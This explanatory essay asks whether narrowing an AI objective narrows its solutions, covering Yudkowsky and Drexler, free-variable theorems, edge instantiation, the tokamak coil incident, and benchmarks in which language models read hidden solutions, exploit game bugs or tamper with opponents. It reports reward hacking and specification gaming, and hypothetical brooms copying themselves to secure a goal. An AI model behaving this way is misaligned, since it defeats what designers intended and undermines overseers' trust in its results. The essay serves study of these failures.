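# Whether narrowing an AI objective narrows the set of solutions it can reach

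## The claim, the reply and the terms of the dispute

Designers give an AI system an objective, which is a score or instruction used to rank its solutions or to accept or reject them. Some objectives are broad, such as running a company well, and others are narrow, such as translating one sentence. Designers often expect a system with a narrow objective to find only narrow solutions, of a kind they could have predicted. AI safety researchers disagree about when that expectation is sound. One side goes back to *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a page on the explanatory website Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The other goes back to K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that argues for building advanced AI as a large collection of limited services.

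### Filling a cauldron

A common example in the literature comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, recast the spell as a computer program in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). Mickey first writes a scoring function, which is the broom's objective. The program also has a set of available actions and a way to predict the score each action will lead to. It then spends some time searching the actions and outputs one with a relatively high predicted score. Soares calls this step "sorta-argmax" because a realistic program doesn't have time to evaluate every action.

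Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This looks about as modest as an objective can be, because it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and doesn't raise the score for water beyond the 90 percent mark.

The action space is everything the broom can do, whether or not Mickey had it in mind. Soares's program takes a set of actions as given, as if somebody had written them all down. Somebody could do that for a simple board game, but not for a broom in a workshop. If the broom can lift a bucket and swing its handle, it can also break a water pipe, even if Mickey never thought about pipes.

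An evaluator is the test, program, model or person that applies the objective to a solution. For the cauldron, it could be a float gauge or Mickey looking over the rim. If a broom jams the float at the top of its travel, it scores 1 with a dry cauldron. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator or the environment instead of doing the intended task. The flooded workshop is a different failure, because the cauldron is full and the gauge reads correctly, but Mickey would have rejected the plan if he had seen how it worked. An unintended solution is any high-scoring solution that the designers would reject if they saw how it worked, and reward hacking is only one source of such solutions.

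The way an AI searches for a plan can change the result even when its objective stays the same. Arbital compares two brooms with the same objective and the same abilities. One always picks the plan with the highest expected score. It can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt, so one more bucket always raises the expected score slightly, and it keeps pouring for as long as it can. The other broom accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. This is a real but limited improvement, because flooding the whole workshop would also meet the 0.95 threshold, and the rule doesn't favor using a bucket over flooding.

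### Reachable, acceptable and selected

Three terms help distinguish what a narrower objective could change from what it could not. The reachable set, *R*, contains all outcomes that some sequence of available actions would bring about. The acceptable set, *S*, contains the reachable outcomes that count as success under the objective. If *U* is the cauldron score, then *S* = {*o* in *R* : *U*(*o*) = 1}. The selected solution, *s*, is the member of *S* that the search returns.

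Suppose Mickey replaces *U* with a stricter objective *U*′ that passes only some of the outcomes *U* passed. The acceptable set shrinks from *S* to a subset *S*′. The reachable set does not change, because its definition does not include the objective.

Almost by definition, the action space, not the objective, determines what a system can reach. Everyone in this dispute can accept that, but it does not settle whether the workshop floods. The dispute is over whether a narrower objective changes *s*, and whether the designers can predict how.

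A search under a narrow objective can avoid bad outcomes in two ways. The objective may exclude them from *S*, as it excludes the flood once Mickey adds "and keep the floor dry". Or they may stay in *S* while the search reliably picks something else, as when a weak broom tries the nearest bucket and never considers the pipes. Designers who trust a narrow objective are relying on one or the other, often without having asked which. The difference matters because the dry-floor condition still applies to a stronger broom, but that broom may no longer try buckets first.

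The word "narrower" can mean two things. Adding a condition makes an objective narrower in the sense that fewer outcomes satisfy it. But people also call an objective narrow when it concerns less of the world, which can let more outcomes satisfy it. "Fill the cauldron" concerns less than "fill the cauldron and look after the workshop", and more outcomes satisfy it because the floor can be in any state. The floor is then a free variable, a feature of the outcome that the system can change and the objective doesn't cover. People who call an AI system safe because its task is narrow usually mean the second sense.

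### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a particular domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

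Tic-tac-toe is small enough to search completely, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky then adds a qualification on which his argument mostly depends. The game runs on a physical computer, and a sufficiently capable player might use the computer's transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The objective is still to win at tic-tac-toe. The transistors were always there, so the player has no new options, but the designers now know about more of them.

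Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* treats chess the same way, with more ordinary examples. A player who wants to win a real game played in person can annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them, switch the pieces while they look away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Here, a domain is rich if people cannot search through its best strategies and its known rules do not firmly rule out surprises.

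Yudkowsky allows that a system may be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, if it searches a part of the space that they handle badly. This answers, at least in part, a likely objection to the radio story, that the problem concerns only machines far cleverer than any person. The problem is worse when the system knows more than people do. He suggests that someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they would lack the facts that explain why it works. Inspecting such a plan in advance would therefore give little protection.

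His motive is precaution. The Alignment Forum's *rich domain* entry, which carries his definition, advises designers to assume that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning, and to flag every point where they rely on it having few options. This is a rule about the burden of proof, not a forecast that most systems with narrow tasks will do something bizarre. Arbital's title refers to "almost all" domains, but the entry puts the claim into practice as a working presumption that assigns at least a one-in-three probability of uncontainability to any superintelligence with more complicated options than a machine that only answers questions about provability in standard set theory.

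Yudkowsky does not oppose limited tasks either. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system with a full range of intellectual abilities, might be easier to make safe if it followed orders of limited scope. For example, it could ask its user questions as it worked. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky adds that a system with a limited task may need only limited powers, so designers can aim for "don't run the search" instead of trying to guarantee that the search returns the right answer. He also warns there that good limits are harder to find than they look. He and Drexler therefore disagree about which limits make a system safer, and by how much.

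### Drexler's reply

Drexler started from a mismatch he saw between theory and practice. Theorists equated advanced AI with powerful agents pursuing goals in the world, while the AI that companies were building looked like a growing set of separate capabilities. Drexler's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* traces the mismatch to early writers, who had no advanced systems to examine. They started with the only intelligence they knew, humans, and abstracted it into a rational agent with a utility function. By 2018, writers could look at real development work instead.

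He saw services there. An AI service is a system that performs a task for a client, either a person or another program, and delivers, in his phrase, "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation. The system may draw on everything known about chemistry, history and human motives, but the job still ends with the translated page. Some services, such as self-driving cars, are agents by any reasonable definition, but their goals have limits. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes limited tasks in nearly the same terms, as tasks a system can accomplish once and for all, in limited space and time and with limited effort.

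Drexler more broadly proposes that enough services, including services that develop new services, would add up to general intelligence without anyone having to build a general agent. *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's 2019 Slate Star Codex post on the report, compares this with physical technology, where engineers built a car, a crane and a gun to do the running, lifting and fighting that evolution had to fit into one body.

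If narrow objectives make AI services predictable, developers could automate most useful work with separate translators, designers and planners, test each one for its own job, and leave the harder problem of building a trustworthy general agent for later, perhaps using the services to help solve it. If they don't, every service brings its own unforeseen options, and any one of thousands of services could cause trouble. Drexler also warns that services could empower people with bad aims, and that several services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

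Drexler does not think a narrow goal is enough. He repeats an observation that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to him around 1990: converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. He also accepts that nobody can safely give a self-improving general agent "seemingly narrow goals that might motivate catastrophic actions". He lists four things that bound an ordinary engineering objective: its purpose, its scope of action, its allocated resources and its permissible side effects. Purpose belongs to the objective as defined above, while scope of action belongs to the action space. Resources and side effects can enter either as hard limits or as penalties in the score. Drexler's central argument, that stronger optimization then suppresses unwanted effects, depends on those penalties. A service therefore differs from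 a general agent with a modest goal in several ways, and if services turn out to be predictable, finding out which difference was responsible will take further work.

### What Drexler wrote and what others have made of it

The services position, condensed into an answer to Yudkowsky, is that such options are rare in well-characterized domains. The wording is not Drexler's, and calling his report a reply to Yudkowsky involves some reconstruction. Drexler wrote it largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and the book he argues with most openly is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He does address the same worry, though, which he describes as plans that "act through unexpected mechanisms with surprising side-effects".

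His own term is "bounded", which he applies mainly to tasks, goals, times and resources. A task can be bounded without having a well-characterized domain, and vice versa. Repairing one fault by noon is a bounded task, even in a million lines of code that nobody fully understands. Playing the best possible game of chess, with no limit on computing power, is unbounded, even though the rules fit on a page.

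"Rare" is also an inference. The closest argument in Drexler's report is that a developer who optimizes a system to carry as little off-task information, modelling and planning as possible leaves it less scope for forming perverse plans. Drexler describes a mechanism and the direction of its effect, but doesn't estimate how many unforeseen options remain.

Slate Star Codex goes further, and readers could easily mistake its interpretation for Drexler's own position. Alexander suggests that a system built with the technology of the time would master the principles behind past successes and failures in its training data, but could not go far beyond them into "completely new out-of-the-box strategies". Surprises would then be rare. But this is Alexander's view of what such systems can do, and it is hard to reconcile with Drexler's text. Drexler observes that search guided by curiosity and imagination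 can "find unexpected solutions", and argues that design services can perform creative search safely. He accepts a system that surprises its designers, as long as the surprise stays within the task.

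## What a narrower objective leaves undetermined

Whether a surprising solution stays within the task depends partly on how much the objective leaves open. A narrower objective leaves less open in one sense of "narrower" but more in the other.

### Counting the acceptable designs

Suppose a design consists of ten on/off switches and the system can build every combination. Its reachable set then contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs. An objective that fixes three switches leaves seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 designs are acceptable. Fixing six switches leaves 2⁴ = 16 acceptable designs.

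A designer can narrow a system's job by adding requirements or by dropping some, and the two changes have opposite effects on the number of acceptable designs. Going from three requirements to six cuts the acceptable designs from 128 to 16. If a designer instead decides that six concerns are too many for one system and keeps only three, the 16 designs that passed before still pass, and so do 112 others.

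The reachable set has 1,024 designs in both cases. Suppose somebody keeps the three-switch objective but locks four of the other switches before the search starts. The system can then reach only 64 designs, and 8 of them are acceptable. That is half as many as under the six-switch objective, though the objective has only three requirements. Restricting the actions of a real system is much harder than locking a switch, but it narrows the possible outcomes without changing the objective.

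Unlike switches, real requirements overlap. If Mickey already requires a full cauldron, also requiring it to be heavy excludes almost nothing. A long list of requirements can therefore leave far more solutions open than it would if the requirements were independent.

An objective can also be narrow in both senses at once. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, compares natural selection with selective breeding for speed. Natural selection rewarded the cheetah's ancestors for any advantage over rivals, and stealth or a different metabolism might have supplied one instead of speed. Toffoli warns that a breeder who insists on speed limits evolution's options so much that a beautiful design may not appear at all. Speed is therefore a stricter target than reproductive success, and it also covers fewer concerns. A breeder who looks only at running times may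 not notice a weak immune system, which natural selection would penalize because an animal that dies young of an infection leaves few descendants.

The size of the acceptable set doesn't determine which design the search will pick. Suppose two of the seven free switches do harm when both are on. A quarter of the 128 acceptable designs have both on, so a system that picked among them at random would do harm a quarter of the time. But an optimizer picks the design with the highest score, so if the score is graded rather than pass/fail and the harmful combination raises it even slightly, the optimizer will pick that combination every time.

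### Why free variables go to extremes

The broom has 12 hours to divide among four chores: carrying water, tending the fire, mopping the floor and dusting the books. Each chore is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour on a chore adds less value than the one before. The best plan is to spend three hours on each, for a total value of 4 × √3 ≈ 6.93.

Now suppose Mickey's objective counts only water and fire. Mopping and dusting become free variables, and an optimizer that starts from the even split will move hours out of them:

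| Hours on water, fire, floor, books | Score under Mickey's objective | Full value |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The objective doesn't penalize a clean floor, but mopping takes up hours, and moving any of those hours to water or fire raises the score. This holds until no mopping hours are left, so the floor gets zero hours rather than just too few.

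The early steps reduce full value only slightly. By the time the broom reaches the 5, 5, 1, 1 split, its score has made 70 percent of the possible gain, while full value has fallen by less than a quarter of its eventual loss. Most of the loss comes from the last two hours. If Mickey checked after the first step, he would see the score up by 0.54 and full value down by 0.10, and he might well think the objective was working.

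Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which the wisher gets exactly what he asked for. The passage comes from his reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk published on the website Edge that called fear of AI takeover a kind of religious myth. Russell answered that the real concern was ordinary competence at making decisions. FHI, the Oxford institute that later published Drexler's report, reprinted the passage as a description of its own position.

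In the chores example, *n* is 4 and *k* is 2. Russell wrote "often", not "always", and gave no conditions in that passage.

### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which the rule holds. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and a robot has an objective that counts only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Three assumptions do most of the work:

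- More of any attribute is always better for the person, if everything else stays the same.
- More of any attribute always uses up more of a shared resource, so at the limit the robot can raise one only by lowering another.
- The robot changes the world gradually but eventually pushes its own score as high as it will go.

Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. Value, score and resource use all vary continuously.

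In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot eventually settles on a final state, every free variable in that state is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the shared resource this frees to raise an attribute that its objective includes. Its score would go up, so the supposed final state was not the best one. They call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not even be bad for the person.

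The second theorem is about harm. Pick any level of value *u*, however low. If the floor of even one free variable lies far enough down, optimization eventually takes the person's value to *u* or below. This holds for every objective that leaves out at least one attribute, provided that the set of states

{ *s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* }

is compact for every *u*. Here *U* is the person's value, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 means that the available resources allow state *s*. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not run off to infinity in any direction. In practical terms, if somebody pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each further unit of an attribute then buys less value for the same resources, while the sacrifices elsewhere keep mounting. The theorem also runs in the other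 direction. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete objective that a robot can maximize while the person's value keeps returning to *u* or higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in the objective. Overall value rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual fall for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

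Either of two changes to the model removes the guarantee of harm. One requires the robot to keep every free variable at its starting level. A suitably designed objective then increases only when the outcome's value to the person does. This is hard in practice because the robot would have to avoid disturbing many variables that nobody has listed.

In the other, a person watches the robot and replaces its objective at regular intervals. That alone guarantees very little, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could wreck a free variable for a tiny gain in its score. The only safe policy against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Replacing the objective helps more if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers a free variable only when the freed resources go into something its objective counts. The person can then repeatedly choose the attributes that currently yield the most value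 per unit of resource and let the robot improve those for a short while. This works as long as some attributes still yield more value per unit of resource than others and the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

### Where the theorem gives out

How much harm follows depends heavily on how low the neglected chore can go. In the chores example, the broom can't spend fewer than zero hours on mopping, so it can't push full value below 4.90. If the broom had been idle for most of the day, with one hour on each chore, full value would have started at 4, and Mickey's faulty objective would have left him better off.

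Neth (2026) makes the same criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* with an example in which people value happiness and beauty equally, but the objective counts only happiness. Optimization lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each. The second theorem shows that harm follows if the floors are low enough, but in many real situations they may not be that low.

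Neth also objects that the compactness condition is too demanding. It excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, as if things could always get worse. When he rescales value to stay between 0 and 1, the optimizer still drives the world into a state that people like less, but the theorem no longer covers the case. So the theorem misses some real failures, and its condition can hold when no failure occurs.

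Neglecting a variable sometimes does no harm. Suppose people value *x* + 2*y*, resources limit *x* + *y* to 5, and the objective counts only *y*. The optimizer drives *x* to its minimum, as the first theorem predicts. But people lose 1 and gain 2 for every unit moved from *x* to *y*, so they would have done the same. When neglecting a variable does cause harm, predicting how soon requires assumptions beyond the theorem about how the robot moves.

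The theorem covers only objectives that leave something out, but an objective that counts everything and weighs it wrongly can do worse. Suppose Mickey counts the hours on all four chores, giving 1 point for each hour on water and 0.9 for each hour on anything else. Three hours on each chore scores 11.1, while 12 hours on water scores 12. The broom therefore carries water all day, and full value falls to √12 ≈ 3.46, below the 4.90 that Mickey got when he left out two chores.

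*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It considers states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would rate even one of those states very low, then some objective that rises with every attribute still drives the world to that state. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. Its best plan can still be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely. The paper shows only that such objectives exist, and notes that its model can't be used to estimate how often training would produce one. But the result means that adding a forgotten variable to the objective does not settle that variable's value unless the designers also get its tradeoffs against the other variables roughly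 right.

### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky's account of the same tendency is older and less formal. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the hypothesis that, for most objectives people might write down for an advanced agent or teach it, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an extreme edge of the solution space. That solution may be a very strange example of what the designers had in mind, or not an example at all.

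Bill Hibbard, for example, proposed giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, and said they could learn to recognize smiles from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill space with molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of faces but not on their size. The most faces fit when each is as small as possible, so the highest-scoring solution looks nothing like the photographs.

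The full version of the cauldron story describes a series of attempted repairs. At first, the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron. Because 4,000 buckets score higher than four, the broom floods the workshop. Mickey anticipates this and forbids the broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The broom then builds other brooms, which it can do while moving less than 50 kilograms itself. Those brooms build more, and the workshop floods again.

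Mickey's ban removed some plans but did not change the ranking of the others. The broom then takes the highest-ranked plan left, which probably also involves a lot of water, since that is what made the banned plan score well. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The ban also left a variable free, because it applied only to what the broom moved and not to what its creations moved.

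Repairs can help. If Mickey requires at least three hours of mopping in the chores example, the optimizer splits the remaining nine hours between water and fire and leaves none for the books, but full value still rises from 4.90 to 5.97. A second rule that protects the books restores the even split. These repairs work because there are only four chores and Mickey knows what they are. In a rich domain, he couldn't list everything he needed to protect.

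In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure how much information a designer must supply in bits, where one bit fixes one on/off switch. They argue that making a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent in a complex environment would take an impractically large number of bits. Their result applies to objectives that rate outcomes alone, whether designers write them by hand or train them from human choices.

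An all-or-nothing score doesn't remove the pressure either, because a maximizing broom still tries to raise its probability of success. Suppose that pouring four buckets and then quietly shutting down succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. If the broom builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks down or somebody removes water, its probability of success may rise to 99.99 percent, which would raise its expected score too.

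That is a gain of 0.0009, and no sensible person would build an army of brooms for it. But nothing in the objective counts against building them, so any gain is enough. A penalty on effort greater than 0.0009 would reverse the choice in this comparison, though writing penalties that work across all plans is harder.

A broom that accepts any good-enough plan could still flood the workshop, and Arbital gives a reason why it might select that plan. If even one part of the broom's program ranks plans by a separate score, that score could favor flooding. For instance, the part that proposes plans might favor those that take up less disk space, and "fill the room with water" might be shorter to store than "add four buckets and shut down safely". The broom might also build a second broom that maximizes, if that is the easiest way to get a good-enough result.

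This argument concerns hypothetical machines, and Arbital presents it as a hypothesis. The entry also states that the problem is much less severe for systems that are not advanced. The argument relies on two premises: that a capable system will not automatically pursue what its designers meant, and that human values are too complicated to write down in full. Someone who expects future systems to interpret instructions as people intend them would reject the first premise. If they were right, the broom's real objective would no longer be the literal score, and the argument would have to start again from whatever objective the broom had acquired.

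### What the argument depends on

The argument depends on the optimizer ranking the options and taking the best. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction for two approaching trains. One of the four possible settings causes a crash. The agent's objective agrees with human judgment on the other three but gives the crash the highest score. An agent that set the switches at random would cause a crash one time in four, while a perfect optimizer would cause one every time.

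In larger worlds the contrast is usually greater, because disasters are harder to reach by accident. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, simple or random behavior is safe and the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over, and a coding agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would be unlikely to get even one accepted. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good results in their model, much as the broom does little damage if it stops at the 5, 5, 1, 1 split. They also observe that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign and that designers could typically fix them by modifying the objective. Their catastrophe result assumes the limiting case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the best available policy, which ordinary deployed systems do not do.

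A variable left out of the objective goes to an extreme when it competes with the goal for something, such as hours, money or space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute in their model does. The color of the broom's bucket doesn't compete with anything, so the objective favors no color and the bucket will be whatever color the program happens to pick. If people care about a variable like this, it may turn out badly by chance, but optimization won't steadily push it in the wrong direction. If a variable does compete but nobody cares about it, like the wear on an old bucket, an extreme value is an efficient use of resources.

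A designer with a narrow objective should therefore worry most about variables that depend on the same resources as the task and that people would miss. This list is shorter than "everything the objective leaves out", but to write it the designer must still know which resources the system's best plans will use. It was obvious that the first broom might use water and time, but not that it might use material to build more brooms.

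Arbital describes three main ways to avoid the extremes. Designers could build a system whose objective covers everything people value, one that optimizes only to a limited degree at every stage, or one that prefers to disturb the world as little as possible. The first is the opposite of giving a system a small range of concerns. The other two are compatible with a small range, but their safety has to come from something other than the smallness of the task.

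## Changing the available actions while the objective stays the same

Designers can also keep the objective the same and remove actions, as in the example of the locked switches. With a real system, they have to know which actions to remove, and a dangerous action may also be useful. A fusion experiment in Switzerland ran into both difficulties.

### Coils in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma away from its walls. Without constant correction, the plasma would touch the wall, lose its heat and damage the vessel. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward.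 The network trained in a simulator and then controlled the real machine, setting a voltage for every coil 10,000 times a second.

Engineers normally decide which coils will control which property of the plasma, then tune a separate controller for each property. Degrave and colleagues let one network use all the coils together. They wanted a "minimally specified" reward, to give the learning algorithm as much freedom as possible in how it reached the target. The reward mainly compared the plasma's position, shape and current with the experimenters' target values.

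This freedom could be useful. When the reward covered only position and current, leaving the plasma's shape free to vary, the network made the plasma less elongated. This harmless change made the task easier by removing a vertical instability that makes plasma hard to control.

Martin Riedmiller, a team leader at DeepMind, described another, less welcome surprise in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL. The first controller that worked on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the Lausanne physicists had not thought possible. But it used coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known to avoid this, but Riedmiller's team didn't, so nothing in the training discouraged it. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid it would eventually break something.

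The plasma really was stable, but the objective did not limit the strain on the machine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior, reports that the team removed the auxiliary coils from the network's action space and trained it again. The new controller kept the plasma stable without straining the machine. Riedmiller himself gave the new constraint as "Do not use the coils in that way", which could also mean that the team banned or penalized only that use of the coils.

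### Removing an action or penalizing its effects

The team could have kept the coils and subtracted points for strain instead. Suppose that training could produce three controllers, and that the penalty is a fixed number of points per unit of strain:

| Use of the auxiliary coils | Plasma score | Strain | Total, penalty of 0.1 | Total, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 5 | 99.5 | 95 |
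| Brief | 99 | 1.5 | 98.85 | 97.5 |
| None | 97 | 1 | 96.9 | 96 |

A penalty of 0.1 is too small to stop heavy use from scoring highest. A penalty of 1 selects brief use, the best compromise. Removing the coils leaves only the last controller, which scores two points lower on plasma control than brief use, but the team doesn't have to measure strain, predict it in a simulator or decide how heavily to penalize it.

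Removing coils does nothing about strain that the network might cause with the remaining coils, whereas an accurate penalty would cover strain from any source.

Degrave and colleagues used both kinds of restriction elsewhere in the project. For an experiment that held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, the operators had disconnected one coil, so the team disabled it in the simulator too. In addition, the power supplies could get stuck at zero output if the network commanded too little voltage while reversing a coil's current. The team couldn't ban reversals without losing much of its control over the plasma, so it changed the reward to penalize currents near zero, and the network learned to apply more voltage when it reversed a current. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides by team member Tracey (2023), also lists stable current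 in one group of coils as part of reward design.

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a controller that combines the two methods on another tokamak. If the network's command would change a coil's voltage too much, the system cuts the command back to the limit. The power equipment also allows each coil's current to cross zero only once, so the reward includes a penalty of 1 for each coil that breaks this rule. The voltage limit applies to the command itself, so it holds however badly the network has learned. The penalty only discourages extra crossings, and it depends on a learned model's prediction of the current, so the network may learn the wrong behavior if that prediction is wrong.

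### Chess with and without a command line

An ordinary chess program takes a position and returns a legal move. White has 20 possible first moves, and none of them affects anything outside the board. A language model told to win at chess has the same objective, but if it can run commands on the computer, it can interfere with the software that runs the game.

Palisade Research tested language models in a setup like this in 2025. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites Palisade's report that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, showed behavior resembling specification gaming, which means meeting the literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. This makes Yudkowsky's point about real chess games more concrete.

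However, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of available actions, because a chess program and a language model also differ in knowledge, search method and training. A conventional chess program could not use a command line even if it had one. A fair test would compare the same model playing the same game with and without the extra actions.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to changing only the available actions. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text-based games, with tools for listing, reading, moving and writing files. In the paper's notation, the action space grows from *A*_E, the moves of the original game, to *A*_E ∪ *A*_W, where *A*_W contains the file tools. The reward stays the same.

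They also planted four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, a model could read a file containing the solution or use a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read the opponent's instructions or write text the opponent would see during play. Each of 12 models played five runs of three games in each setting, and a run counted as a hack if the model used an exploit at least once.

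| Exploit | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Using a bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Changing what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Without the file tools, a model could not use the hidden solution or either opponent exploit, because no legal move in the game opens or changes a file. The bug is a less clear test of the effect of available actions, because the researchers planted it by changing the game itself, and the file tools mainly helped a model discover it.

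The available actions limited which exploits were possible, but did not determine how often models used them. The new actions made the same exploits available to every model, yet GPT-5.4 had an average hack rate of 8.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast had one of 28.5 percent. A model's rate on one exploit was also a poor guide to its rate on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely of the 12 models to use a bug, at 8 percent, and by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent saw, at 31.4 percent.

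A short test could also miss exploits. In a separate experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again.

### When a proxy score can be exploited

A proxy is a score that stands in for what people value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a system can raise a proxy at the expense of what people value. It shows that designers usually can't make a proxy safe by leaving terms out of it, which the paper describes as making it "narrower". Whether a proxy can be exploited depends on which policies the system may use.

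A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and it may choose at random with fixed probabilities. Let Π be the set of allowed policies, and let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. The definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, calls the pair of reward functions hackable relative to Π and an environment if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

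*J*₁(π) > *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) < *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π increases expected return under one reward function and decreases it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose Mickey's float gauge reads 1 whenever the cauldron is at least half full, and 0 otherwise. A half-full cauldron is worth 1 to him and a full one is worth 3.

| Policy | Gauge, on average | Value to Mickey, on average |
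|---|---|---|
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 |
| Fill it halfway | 1 | 1 |
| Fill it completely | 1 | 3 |
| Toss a coin: leave it empty or fill it completely | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the broom can only choose between always leaving the cauldron empty, always filling it halfway and always filling it completely, the gauge is unhackable. The broom may stop halfway because the gauge gives the same reading for half full and full, but no switch that raises the reading lowers the value. The gauge becomes hackable if the broom can also toss a coin to decide between leaving the cauldron empty and filling it completely. Switching from the coin toss to always filling halfway raises the average reading from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the average value from 1.5 to 1. The gauge and Mickey's values are the same in both cases.

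Mickey could buy a better gauge that reads 0 for empty, 1 for half full and 2 for full. This gauge is unhackable for all four policies in the table. But suppose the broom can also flip a biased coin to fill the cauldron 40 percent of the time and leave it empty otherwise. That policy has an average reading of 0.8 and an average value of 1.2. Filling halfway has a higher reading of 1 but a lower value of 1, so the better gauge is hackable too.

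Skalse and colleagues prove two general results behind this pattern. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates them, with a correction to the second:

- In any environment, if Π contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π.
- For any environment, any finite set of policies Π whose visit counts are not collinear, and any reward function *R*₁, there is a non-trivial reward function *R*₂ such that *R*₁ and *R*₂ are unhackable but not equivalent.

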